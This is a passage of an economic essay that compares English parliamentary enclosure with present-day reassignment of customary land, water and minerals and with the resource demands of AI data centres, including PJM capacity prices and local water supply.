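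If the MPs' strictness affected harvests only through enclosure, then enclosure raised wheat yields by an estimated 45 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 82 per cent. It also applies only to parishes where the chance of success affected the decision to enclose, which probably had the most to gain. Heldring and colleagues estimate that the average effect across all parishes was 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or about 10 to 11 per cent.

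The assumption could be wrong if neighbouring parishes had something else in common, such as good access to markets. The paper checked this by leaving out the nearest parishes when calculating the success rate. The result hardly changed until about 100 were left out, and then it fell to zero. That may be because the more distant parishes had different MPs, but some local advantage could also explain part of the result.

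Heldring and colleagues also tracked rents on land owned by charities. These rose by about 25 per cent after enclosure, compared with rents on plots that stayed unenclosed. McCloskey's method converts such an increase into a productivity gain by multiplying it by land's share of national income. If that share is 30 per cent, a 25 per cent rise in rent implies a 7.5 per cent rise in productivity. The calculation assumes that rents before enclosure matched what the land was worth, which Allen disputes, so even 7.5 per cent may be too high.

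Yields can rise by more than productivity because farmers may use more labour, fencing and drainage to get the extra wheat. Enclosed parishes also had better roads and grew more turnips, which restore the soil, and both could have raised yields. But Wilson (2025), in *Beyond enclosure*, finds little evidence that productivity rose on estates in north Shropshire between 1740 and 1840, even though they changed greatly. Overall, enclosure most likely raised output moderately, with much larger gains in some villages.

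The evidence that landowners gained is more consistent. Heldring and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has land of equal value and 1 if one person has all of it. Enclosure raised the coefficient by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. This shows land becoming concentrated in fewer hands. They counted tenants as owning nothing, but their data leave out labourers who neither owned nor rented land, and so miss many of the poorest villagers.

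### A workforce without land

In *Capital*, Karl Marx argued that landowners used enclosure to take the people's land and so "set free" the landless wage workers who he thought were essential to industrial capitalism. Heldring and colleagues tested this with the 1851 census, which recorded where people were born and where they lived.

About 5 per cent of all parishes sent the largest shares of their migrants to Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, the centre of the new industries. Parishes that Parliament had enclosed were 3 percentage points more likely to be in this group. But people usually moved short distances, and many enclosed parishes were in the Midlands and the north. Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than others to work in manufacturing, even if they went north.

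Most people who lost access to land probably did not go straight into a factory. Many stayed in farming, which employed a growing number of men. The historian J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that enclosed farms needed more labour, for jobs such as hedging, ditching and hoeing turnips. Allen later estimated that the number of men working in English and Welsh agriculture rose from 612,000 in 1750 to 643,000 in 1800 and 985,000 in 1850.

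More jobs did not necessarily make workers better off. The population nearly tripled over the same century, so farming employed a shrinking share of it. Much of the work was also seasonal. Even the 45 per cent increase in yields is slightly less than workers would have needed to end up better off in Baker and Conning's example. Marx was broadly right that more families came to depend on wages, but enclosure was only one of the causes.

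### Comparing enclosure with an automated sector

An automated company could take land legally, and without corrupt officials, by a procedure much like the English one. It could publish notices, hold hearings and compensate everyone with a recognised right. If the law weighted consent by the value of the land each owner held, a company that already owned most of a district could outvote the remaining households.

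Customary users today would also struggle to prove their claims, as the widow did. Satellite images might help herders show where their animals have grazed for the past thirty years, which is evidence she didn't have. But a court would still have to accept that grazing land for thirty years creates a right to it.

Supporters of enclosure called it improvement. The moralist William Paley complained in 1785 that common rights condemned land to "perpetual sterility". People now argue similarly that land should go to its most productive user, and an automated company might have a much stronger claim to be that user than an English landowner did. The landowners' claim was at least partly true, but the people who lost their rights did not receive the gain in output.

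The comparison between enclosure and an AI-driven economy is weakest on employment. An English landowner who enclosed a common still needed ploughmen and harvesters, and people who left the village could look for work in fast-growing towns. An automated sector would offer displaced people neither kind of work.

Most enclosed land in England also kept producing food. A villager who lost a cow could buy bread made from the extra wheat if he had a wage. A solar farm or a mine usually takes land out of food production.

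English landowners also bore some of the cost of local poverty, because each parish had to support its own destitute people through a tax on local property. If enclosure left families without a living, the landowner and his tenants could expect to pay more. A company with automated mines in another country has no obligation to help support the local poor unless that country's government imposes one.

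Outsiders today may have more political power than English commoners did. Less than 10 per cent of the English population could vote, and about 85 per cent of parliamentary elections were uncontested, according to Heldring and colleagues. Villagers who objected to a bill could petition the committee, but most could not vote against the MPs on it. Outsiders in a modern democracy could vote, though a few thousand herders in a country of fifty million would still need other voters to take their side.

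## How states and investors reassign customary land, water and minerals today

States formally own much customary land, so a company that wants it today often needs only a lease, whereas English landowners needed an act of Parliament to overrule neighbours who refused. *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the International Land Coalition and the French research centre CIRAD, reports that governments do not recognise customary claims to 2.7 billion hectares, about a fifth of the world's land. On another 1.7 billion hectares, governments let customary holders use the land but have not documented them as its owners.

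### How land in use becomes "idle"

Officials who lease out customary land often describe it as idle. Suppose a family clears two hectares of bush, grows crops there for two years, then moves on and leaves the plot to recover for ten. The family needs twelve hectares for this rotation, and ten of them are unplanted in any given year. A surveyor who visits once will see ten idle hectares. If a ministry leases them to a company, the family has to farm the same two hectares every year until the soil wears out. Seasonal pasture can also be mistaken for idle land, because herders who need it for three months leave it empty for nine.

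Baker and Conning (2021), in *The Transformations of Customary Property Regimes in Africa*, explain why users find it hard to prove such a surveyor wrong. People keep customary land by living on it, using it and meeting their obligations to a community that backs their claim in return. This is little extra burden if they want to live there anyway, whereas surveying and registering land is expensive. But the central state has no record of most of these claims, so anyone, local or outsider, who can pay for the paperwork may get legal title to land that belongs to somebody else by custom.

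Recognising custom does not protect everyone who depends on it. LPE Project's *Law and Political Economy of Commodity Rushes* describes a farmer who had moved to an area many years earlier and worked land there without owning it. The traditional chief, who had the power to allocate the land, leased it to an agribusiness company. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the farmer was an authorised user, with no say over who else could enter.

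### The land rush after 2008

Food prices jumped in 2007 and 2008, and investors hurried to secure farmland abroad. Lay, Anseeuw and colleagues (2021), in *Taking stock of the global land rush*, analysed the Land Matrix, a database of large land deals. By 2020 the database held 1,865 deals covering 33 million hectares. Investors had concluded 1,560 of them, covering 30 million hectares, an area about the size of Italy.

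Other totals differ. FAO, ILC and CIRAD give 26.7 million hectares of farmland since 2000, while FIAN (2025), which campaigns for the right to food, puts transnational land deals at about 65 million hectares. Secrecy makes any total uncertain. Fewer than one in ten investors, for example, publishes the price. Even FIAN's figure is little more than 1 per cent of the world's customary land. Most customary users have kept their land, though perhaps partly because no rich buyer has wanted it yet.

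Many of the deals went badly. Half of those for jatropha, an oilseed shrub that investors hoped to turn into biofuel, had failed by 2020, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. Companies ran out of money, underestimated the cost of setting up or found that the crop did not grow as they expected. Lay and colleagues estimate that only 30 to 73 per cent of the land under concluded deals had gone into production, a wide range because the records are incomplete. That left between 9 and 22 million hectares not yet in production, including land that some governments had described as "idle" when they took it from the people using it.

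When a project fails, the land does not necessarily go back to its customary holders. In *The 'return' of land grabbing?*, Serrano, Hall and colleagues (2025) argue that even a collapsed plan can attract investors and make other deals easier. In *The value of so-called 'failed' large-scale land acquisitions*, Borras, Franco and colleagues (2022) think that the area of working farms understates the extent of the land rush.

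Deals slowed after 2013, as investors expected lower crop prices and some governments suspended land sales or cut their support for biofuels. But demand has since spread to carbon storage, conservation and renewable energy. FAO cites a 2022 warning that governments' climate pledges would require nearly 1.2 billion hectares to remove carbon from the air, forty times the area of the concluded deals. Down To Earth's *Nearly 60 per cent of customary lands in 64 countries* reports that industrial and commercial activities put pressure on almost 60 per cent of the customary land that researchers have mapped in those countries, and that renewable energy overlaps with the most of this land. An overlap does not necessarily mean that people lose land, because a planned wind farm may never be built or may leave room for grazing.

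The buyers have also become harder to identify. Companies and financial firms now account for about 70 per cent of the large transactions that researchers track. According to Serrano and colleagues, 40 per cent of Land Matrix deals involving financial firms have links to entities in tax havens. Villagers who hope to embarrass a project's shareholders may be unable to identify them.

### Deals that took commons

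Dell’Angelo, D’Odorico and colleagues (2017), in *The Tragedy of the Grabbed Commons*, collected 56 cases in 27 countries from peer-reviewed articles about land grabbing and large land acquisitions. They classified a case as "commons grabbing" if it met three conditions:

- the land was common property or public land, or came under more than one system of law;
- people had been farming it or using it on a small scale;
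- the acquisition involved coercion.

Forty-four of the 56 cases met all three. But the definition of coercion is broad. In 19 cases there was no open conflict, and the researchers inferred coercion from signs such as corruption, a large imbalance of power or the absence of any reported consent.

National governments favoured the acquisition in 50 of the 56 cases. Investors most often used a government lease, which they did in 30 cases, including all 13 with violent conflict. This is plausibly because a ministry can lease land without asking the people who live there, whereas someone who sells land has at least agreed to a price.

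None of the 16 cases in which investors gained land through titling programmes or other government policies involved open conflict, but the land's users did not necessarily agree. People may not protest about an entry in a register until somebody acts on it, and by then it may be too late to object.

The researchers searched for articles that used the phrase "land grab", so they probably found more disputed deals than a random sample would contain. They say their cases are not statistically representative. Their figures also cannot establish their conclusion that large deals preferentially target common land. Just over half the cases involved common property, but most land in sub-Saharan Africa is customary, so investors who chose sites there at random would mostly choose customary land. The study is better evidence of how investors get land than of how often they take it from commons users.

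Dell'Angelo and colleagues also point out that the lack of individual titles, which once stopped families from selling common land, can now keep them out of the negotiations.

### The case for these investments

Governments and investors usually defend large land deals by promising higher yields, jobs, roads and tax revenue. In Zambia, maize yields rose by 20 per cent on small farms near large ones, but Lay and colleagues found that such effects were rare in sub-Saharan Africa, mainly because smallholders could not afford the large farms' methods or use them on small plots. Only 15 per cent of concluded deals included contract farming, in which smallholders grow crops for the company.

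Information on promised infrastructure exists for only 15 per cent of concluded deals. Investors had delivered the infrastructure in about half of those, though some may have built roads or clinics that nobody recorded. Governments have collected little tax because they often exempt the companies from customs duties and income tax, and they sometimes subsidise them.

The effect on jobs depends on the crop. Smallholder farms provide an estimated two permanent jobs per hectare. Large farms that grow vegetables or roses can match this, but semi-mechanised farms in India employ one worker for about 7 hectares, and highly mechanised farms in South America employ one for about 100. At those rates, smallholdings covering 10,000 hectares would employ 20,000 people, while a highly mechanised farm of the same size would employ 100.

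In the enclosure model, this makes Λ, the ratio of workers per hectare on enclosed land to workers per hectare on open land, equal to 0.005. Once such farms had enclosed nine-tenths of the land, people would earn 47 per cent of what they used to, compared with 46 per cent if the farms employed nobody. For a district of smallholders, a modern grain farm would therefore be almost as bad as a fully automated one. Many South American farms replaced forest or cattle ranches, however, so they did not displace 200 smallholders for every worker they hired.

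The evidence on food is mixed. Households that specialise in cash crops eat a slightly less varied diet, but the extra income partly makes up for it. Losing a garden matters more where there are few markets and little paid work. Water may be a greater worry. About a third of the land deals are in dry regions, and roughly a tenth of all deals would use dry land to grow crops that need a lot of water, such as cotton or sugar cane.

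Investors also seldom obtained consent from the people affected. Among more than 250 deals with information on consultation, only 15 per cent were reported to have had free, prior and informed consent, and almost 45 per cent were reported to have had no consultation.

The strongest evidence that large land investments can reduce poverty comes from Asia. Oil palm has lifted millions of Indonesians out of poverty, and land deals for various crops have reduced poverty in Laos. According to Lay and colleagues, these successes had three things in common: smallholders took part, they had the skills to grow the new crops, and the deals did not compete for land that smallholders or herders were using. In Indonesia, smallholders now farm more than 40 per cent of the oil palm area.

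The last condition often pushed plantations into forests instead. On the land covered by 964 tropical deals that researchers could locate, a fifth of the forest standing in 2000 was gone by 2019. Some people make their living from forests, so a deal that spares farmland can still take land they use in common.

Automation would make the first condition harder to meet. Indonesian smallholders benefited because they could grow the same fruit as the plantations and sell it at a price that made the work worthwhile. If machines made plantation fruit much cheaper, smallholders could still grow the crop but might earn very little from it.

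### Chile's 1981 Water Code

In many places, whoever gets the land also gets the use of its water. Chile's military government separated the two in the Water Code of 1981. Bauer explains in *Chile's Maipo Basin* that the previous code was part of a 1967 land reform law. The new code made water rights property that holders could sell without selling any land. Garcia adds in *Governing Privatized Commons* that holders can pass these rights to their heirs and that the constitution protects the rights from expropriation.

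The Chilean state granted new water rights to anyone who applied, on a first-come, first-served basis. The University of Montpellier's *In Chile, the excesses of the "water markets"* argues that this favoured large companies, which could afford to prepare an application. Indigenous communities often did not apply, because they had always regarded water as part of the land.

Suppose a family has watered five hectares from the same stream for generations but has never registered a right to the water. If a fruit company applies for that water and gets it, the water has been reassigned. The family still has title to its land but no legal claim to the water that makes the land worth farming.

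The Code also made outbidding easier, because a mine could buy water from farmers without buying their farms. A registered right did not guarantee any water either. Courts limited the government's power to interfere with existing rights, so it was difficult to stop upstream users from taking large amounts during a shortage. Garcia notes that this left people downstream without the water they were entitled to. A small farmer in Chile could therefore lose water by any of the three routes.

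Supporters of the Code expected secure rights to encourage investment, and they were at least partly right. *Property Rights and Markets*, a study of four agricultural censuses spanning 40 years, finds that farmers replaced irrigated cereals with fruit orchards. Orchards take years to pay off, so planting them makes sense only if the water is secure. But the total irrigated area did not grow, which suggests the Code mostly formalised existing use.

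A national total can stay the same while water moves from one farm to another, so we cannot tell from it how many small farmers lost water. In a doctoral dissertation, Torres Salinas traces such losses among peasants in central and southern Chile to forestry, irrigation and hydropower projects.

Two widely quoted figures need careful reading. Rodrigo Mundaca, who leads a campaign for access to water, said in Global Issues' *Laissez Faire Water Laws Threaten Family Farming in Chile* (2015) that a single power company held 81 per cent of "non-consumptive" rights. Those rights mainly cover hydropower, which returns the water to the river, so the figure is not a share of the water that farmers could have consumed. The number of villages, small towns and neighbourhoods that relied on tanker trucks for water doubled in 2016, according to the head of the state water department in IPS's *Defence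 of Right to Water Drives Call for Land Reform in Chile* (2017). But Chile was also in a long drought, so the Code was not the only cause.

Until Chile amended its Water Code in 2022, the Code's strong protection of property mostly helped people who already had registered water rights, and made it harder to correct the original allocation. If a government gave customary land to automated companies and protected their titles just as strongly, later governments could have the same difficulty correcting that allocation.

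### Minerals under other people's land

In most countries the state owns the minerals underground, even beneath land with an undisputed private title. A smallholder who could use a deed to keep out a farming company may therefore be unable to keep out a mining company.

In 2022 a team of researchers mapped 5,097 mining projects to see how many could affect Indigenous peoples and peasants. The projects included working mines and possible future ones, all with reported deposits of at least one of about 30 minerals used in low-carbon energy. The team found 54 per cent of the projects on or near Indigenous land and 33 per cent on or near peasant land. Since 18 per cent were on or near both, 69 per cent were on or near at least one of the two.

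No complete world map of Indigenous or peasant land exists, so the researchers estimated both. For Indigenous land, they started with an existing map and drew a 10-kilometre radius around each project. They also counted projects in deserts, polar regions and tropical rainforests if the surrounding area had fewer than 100 people per square kilometre. For peasant land, they looked for crops or pasture near projects in thinly populated areas, and left out the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

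These rules probably include some projects that would not take anyone's land. A mine 9 kilometres from a village might never touch its fields, and not everyone in a thinly populated desert is Indigenous. The method could also miss nomadic groups, as well as people affected by river pollution, which can spread much more than 10 kilometres from a mine. The 69 per cent is best read as the share of projects where such conflicts are plausible.

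The share also varies by mineral. About 85 per cent of the known lithium in these projects is on or near Indigenous land, and 83 per cent of the graphite, another battery mineral, is on or near peasant land.

A mine can also need more land long after the state has approved it. At Porgera, a gold mine on customary land in Papua New Guinea, the pits and waste heaps expanded more than fortyfold between 1987 and 2017. The waste spread into places where people grew food and collected water.

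### How much of the demand comes from AI

Most of the growth in demand for these minerals comes from batteries, power grids and renewable energy. The International Energy Agency's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* attributes about 75 per cent of the growth in demand for key energy minerals in 2025 to the energy sector. The agency projects that lithium demand will more than triple by 2040 under current policies.

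Data centres need much less. The Oregon Group, an investment newsletter, reports IEA forecasts that data centre growth will require 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030, equal to about 2 per cent of world demand in 2024. The shares are 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium, a metal used in some computer chips and power equipment.

Forecasts of copper demand vary widely. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, expects annual demand to rise from 28.3 million tonnes in 2025 to 42.4 million in 2040, twice the IEA's forecast increase of 7 million. S&P Global's *Substantial Shortfall in Copper Supply Widens* (2026) assigns 23 million tonnes of the 2040 total to ordinary uses and 15.7 million to the energy transition, which leaves about 3.7 million, or 9 per cent, for data centres and defence together.

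Gallium accounts for the largest percentage but may pose the least threat to anyone's land. Producers mainly recover it while processing aluminium and zinc, so a higher gallium price is more likely to lead refineries to extract it from material they already handle than to lead companies to open new mines. China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, which is a serious risk for chip makers but doesn't give anyone a reason to take grazing land. Copper and lithium may pose a greater threat to land because companies open mines specifically to extract them.

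The division between AI and energy is not exact, because data centres need power lines and, according to IEA analysts, use many of the same minerals as energy technologies. A large automated sector would make it even less exact, because driverless trucks and mobile robots need lithium, copper and rare earths for their batteries and electric motors, in addition to whatever the data centres used.

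## What AI's data centres take now

Data centres account for only a small part of the growth in mineral demand, but they draw electricity and water from the same networks as households. They still mostly serve people, directly or through other companies, and are not yet the kind of automated sector the argument describes. Most of the people who object to them have jobs and pay utility bills. But their neighbours can already lose resources by all three routes, and researchers have begun to measure some of the losses.

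### Electricity

American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). That was 4.7 per cent of the country's total, or enough for about 18 million average American homes. The report's central forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of the total, with a range from 521 to 843 TWh. On the central forecast, data centres would cause a third of the growth in American electricity demand between 2024 and 2030.

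Estimates of present use in the United States vary widely. Canary Media, a news site, reports that American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025, more than the United Kingdom generated. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives a similar figure from the International Energy Agency, about 7 per cent of American demand. A year's growth probably can't explain the gap between these figures and the Berkeley count, because use would have had to rise by 63 per cent. The Berkeley count leaves out cryptocurrency mining, which may explain some of the gap. Worldwide, data centres used nearly 2 per cent of electricity in 2025, and their consumption rose 17 per cent from the year before (Storrow 2026, *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*).

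Data centres take a much larger share of electricity in some places. They used nearly 26 per cent of Virginia's electricity in 2023, compared with 2.8 per cent of New York's, according to *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief for the Pacific Institute, which studies water policy.

### Water for cooling and for power plants

Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water. They also use water indirectly, because the gas, coal and nuclear plants that supply their electricity need it. The Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*, a 2026 paper for campaigners and their funders, puts direct consumption in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year. That is roughly eighteen days of New York City's supply, which is about a billion gallons a day. The paper also cites an estimate that power plants consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023 to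 generate electricity for data centres, or about seven months of the city's supply.

Irrigation uses over 100 times as much water as all American data centres, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump. In Maricopa County, Arizona, one of the driest parts of the country, the institute expected data centres to use about 900 million gallons in 2025 and golf courses 29 billion. The institute is defending the industry, but the industry's opponents also accept that data centres use a small share of the country's water.

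Data centres' water use matters more to the towns that supply it. Cooley and Shimabuku collected figures for 65 facilities around the world, mostly from Google's and Microsoft's own reports. The median facility withdrew 121,000 gallons a day, about as much as 400 American homes, and the largest withdrew 3.9 million. Three-quarters of the water was fit to drink. The median facility evaporated or otherwise consumed 74 per cent of the water it withdrew, whereas homes and offices return most of theirs through the drains.

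Cooley and Shimabuku cite a finding that two-thirds of the American data centres built or in development since 2022 are in areas of high water stress, where people already use much of the available supply.

A data centre can cool its computers with almost no water. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, describes such systems as only slightly more expensive. But dry cooling generally needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. For one company's planned data centres in Louisiana, evaporative cooling, which uses water, would cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent at the summer peak. Dry cooling may therefore save water in the host town but increase water use at a power plant elsewhere.

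### Land

The buildings take up little land. New Jersey's data centres have about seven million square feet of space, which would cover 65 hectares if it were all on one floor, less than a fifth of Central Park. Car parks, substations and the empty land around the buildings would add to that.

Generating their electricity could take much more land. A hectare of solar panels in the United States generates roughly a gigawatt-hour a year. If solar farms supplied all 649 TWh of the Berkeley forecast for 2030, they would cover 649,000 hectares, about the area of Delaware. Developers are instead building many gas plants, which need far less land.

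New American data centres are also increasingly planned for rural areas. According to a Pew Research Center analysis cited by Cooley and Shimabuku, 87 per cent of existing data centres are in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. *Data Drain* (Gorey, 2025), an article for the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy, describes communities across the country competing for data centres with tax breaks, though many of these communities are not prepared for the demand for land, water and power.

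### How one customer's demand raises another's bill

A data centre in Virginia can make electricity more expensive in New Jersey. Both states belong to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid and the wholesale market for 67 million people in thirteen states and Washington, D.C. Besides paying for electricity, PJM's customers pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. PJM sets this payment, called the capacity price, by auction, and every winning plant gets the same price.

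Suppose existing customers need 100 megawatts, and the owner of the most expensive plant needed to supply them asks for $30 per megawatt per day. Every plant owner gets that price, so the customers pay $3,000 a day. A data centre then needs 5 more megawatts, and the owner of the only plant left asks for $270. Every owner now gets $270, so the existing customers pay $27,000 a day for the same 100 megawatts, and the data centre pays $1,350.

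The table gives PJM's actual prices, and what each would cost a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak.

| Year of supply | Capacity price per megawatt-day | Cost to the household per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $32 |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $296 |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $360 |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $365 |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $356 |

The last three prices would have been higher if PJM had not capped them. High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, which would bring prices down again. But in the latest auction, according to Power Magazine, only 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity won contracts, while the forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 megawatts. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame slow permits, equipment shortages and investors' doubts about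 future demand. Owners of existing plants may also have little reason to build. In the model in *AI for AI* (2026), each new plant lowers the price an investor earns on all its other plants, so investment eventually stops even though data centres keep arriving.

PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 per cent, of capacity charges over the last four auctions to data centres (*Market Monitor Report*, 2026). That figure includes charges for data centres that PJM expects but nobody has built yet, so households may be paying for some that never open.

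Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. In *Full of Cold Air*, they estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the power and computing industries. Both explanations could be partly right, because demand from data centres costs households more if the auction is badly designed.

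### Have households paid more?

Until 2024, data centres probably did not raise most Americans' electricity bills, and they may have lowered them. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a new customer can reduce everyone else's share. Suppose a network costs $1 billion a year and its customers use 8 billion kilowatt-hours, so they pay an average of 12.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre then uses another 2 billion and requires upgrades costing $100 million a year, the average falls to 11 cents. The average would rise only if the upgrades cost more than $250 million a year.

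*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centre growth between 2019 and 2024 lowered the average household's electricity rate by 6 per cent. Companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so simply comparing states with more and fewer data centres could be misleading. The paper instead compares states by the length of interstate highway each had in a 1947 federal plan. That length helps predict where data centres went and, after accounting for population and income, should have no other effect on electricity prices.

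That assumption is hard to check, since highways also attracted factories and suburbs. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor, though the result passes a test designed for weak predictors. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute that power companies largely fund. Even so, other studies of the period also found no general rise. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Garimella, 2026) describes a study of 22,834 postal areas in 24 states. A nearby data centre added about $2.09 to a typical monthly bill, but the effect disappeared when the researchers compared whole utility territories.

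The studies end just before the jump in PJM's capacity price reached households. In June 2025 New Jersey bills rose by 17 to 20 per cent, although the state has few large data centres. PJM's monitor attributed 63 per cent of the rise in the capacity price to data centres. A comparison of neighbourhoods with and without data centres would not show this effect, because everyone in the region pays the higher price.

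Data centres are not the only reason electricity costs more. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. According to Monitoring Analytics, $11.11 of the new price came from data centres' effect on capacity charges, and most of the increase was in the price of electricity itself. But the $11.11 leaves out any effect data centres had on electricity and transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026).

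Texas has no capacity auction, but households there could face similar increases. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if, by 2030, developers built all 371 data centres they have announced in the state. Household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 more a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About 68 per cent of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. If companies could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase would be 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour.

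Developers will probably not build everything they have announced, but the increase would not shrink in proportion. If only a quarter of the new demand materialised, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents if all of it did.

This is a mild form of outbidding, in which data centres can pay more for scarce generating capacity and households have to match the price or use less. A household with a wage can usually pay an extra $16 a month, though some will struggle. The £50,000 rent in the earlier example was more than the household's whole income, and there is no evidence in these figures that electricity prices are rising towards that level.

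### When the pipes are too small

Water companies have to build for the hottest day of the year, and data centres that cool by evaporation use most of their water in hot weather. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that a data centre's highest daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times, a facility that averages 121,000 gallons a day would need pipes and treatment works for 726,000.

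Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030 if they use water as they did in 2024. That is about 1 per cent of what public water systems withdraw. But supplying them on the hottest days would require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity, roughly what New York City uses on an average day. If data centres cut the water they need by 10 per cent every year, they would require 227 to 604 million gallons a day of new capacity.

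Data centres can quickly exhaust a small water system. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. An official at the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". According to county records in Virginia, expanding one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to other places and hold back their development. The water authority there would have to find a new source decades earlier than planned, and a new source can take twenty years to bring into use.

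Developers often pay for upgrades to local water systems. A company in Wisconsin requested 1.2 million gallons a day in a town with less than 2 million to spare, and is paying more than $100 million for the work that followed. Upgrades can't always meet the demand, because the river or aquifer may have no more water available. If a town borrows to expand its system and the project then shrinks or closes, residents may end up paying.

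Few data centres pump from their own wells, so it is not yet typical for one to dry up a smallholder's well. Most of the competition for water is within public systems, where officials decide how much each customer can have and can set conditions on the supply.

### Google in Oregon, Uruguay and Chile

Google opened a data centre in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, in 2006. In 2021 it wanted to build two more. It offered to pay about $28.5 million for improvements to the city's water system and to transfer its rights to groundwater under a former aluminium smelter to the city. The city council agreed.

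The deal may have been good for The Dalles, but residents had to judge it without knowing how much water Google used, because the city treated the figure as a trade secret. When *The Oregonian* newspaper asked for the figure, the city went to court to keep it private. The city gave up in 2022, and the records showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of all the water used in the city.

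In Uruguay, Google planned a data centre in Canelones, near Montevideo, that would have used 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day. A researcher had to go to court to get that figure. The constitution has treated access to drinking water as a fundamental right since a 2004 referendum, and the state owns the country's rivers and groundwater. In 2023 a drought left Montevideo so short of fresh water that the state water company added salty estuary water to the tap supply. Protests followed, and Google changed its design to use less water (Firmin 2026, *Communities vs. Datacentres*), then went ahead with a smaller, air-cooled version.

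Google had an environmental permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could draw 169 litres a second from the aquifer beneath the city. Chile treats water rights as private property, and residents could not veto the use of the water, so opponents challenged the permit. In 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit and told Google to take account of how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google said it would start again with a design that used air cooling.

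In both countries Google could afford an alternative, which made it easier to give way. A company that could make its product only with that aquifer's water would have had much more reason to fight. Google also depends on the goodwill of governments and customers, whereas an automated sector that sold only to other machines might not.

### Moratoria and cancelled projects

Some local governments have temporarily stopped approving data centres while they write rules. By early 2026, according to the Water Foundation, legislators in at least eleven states had introduced bills for such moratoria, and dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoria of their own. In the first three months of the year, local campaigns led developers to cancel 20 projects worth about $41 billion, and more than 100 new campaigns began.

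The 20 cancellations equal less than 1 per cent of the nearly 3,000 data centres in development in the United States. Developers can also move to a place that wants the tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, and their taxes have helped it lower homeowners' tax rate. Elsewhere, a town that grants tax breaks may get few permanent jobs and much less revenue than it expected.

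A moratorium on data centres protects a town's water much better than its electricity bills. Water is expensive to move over long distances, so a data centre in the next state will probably not drain the local reservoir, but it can raise electricity prices across the whole region. In *Data centers and your electric bills*, written for an Illinois consumer group, Sherman (2026) warns residents that blocking a nearby project will not keep their bills down.

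### Charging data centres for what they cost

Regulators can instead make data centres pay for the grid they need. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator ordered large new data centres in one utility's territory to pay for at least 85 per cent of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to twelve years. If a company reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40, it pays for 85. Other customers are then less likely to have to pay for an oversized power line. After the order, requests for connections in the territory fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many of the earlier requests had been speculative.

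Charging data centres for power lines would not address the higher price of generation. In the Texas model, even if data centres paid for every transmission upgrade, households would still face about two-thirds of the increase. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to take data centres out of the main capacity auction and buy power for them in a separate one, so that they pay for their own capacity. PJM proposed an additional auction in August 2026, but Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that its success depends on states protecting their customers from the costs.

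The question remained open in November, when the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction. They feared that consumers would pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). Seven large technology companies had signed a White House pledge in March to protect other customers from higher bills, but the pledge is harder to enforce than a tariff.

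Politicians have reason to act because the people paying these bills are voters who outnumber data centre owners, an advantage that a few thousand outsiders would not have.

### Native nations

Of the people in these disputes, Indigenous communities that hunt, fish or gather on land they do not own are the closest to being outside the AI economy. In Alberta, leaders of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation signed Treaty 8 with the Canadian government in 1899. The treaty promised the Nation the right to keep hunting, trapping and fishing across the territory, except on land "taken up from time to time" for settlement, mining and other purposes. Each new project can therefore shrink the area where the Nation can use that right, without any change to the treaty.

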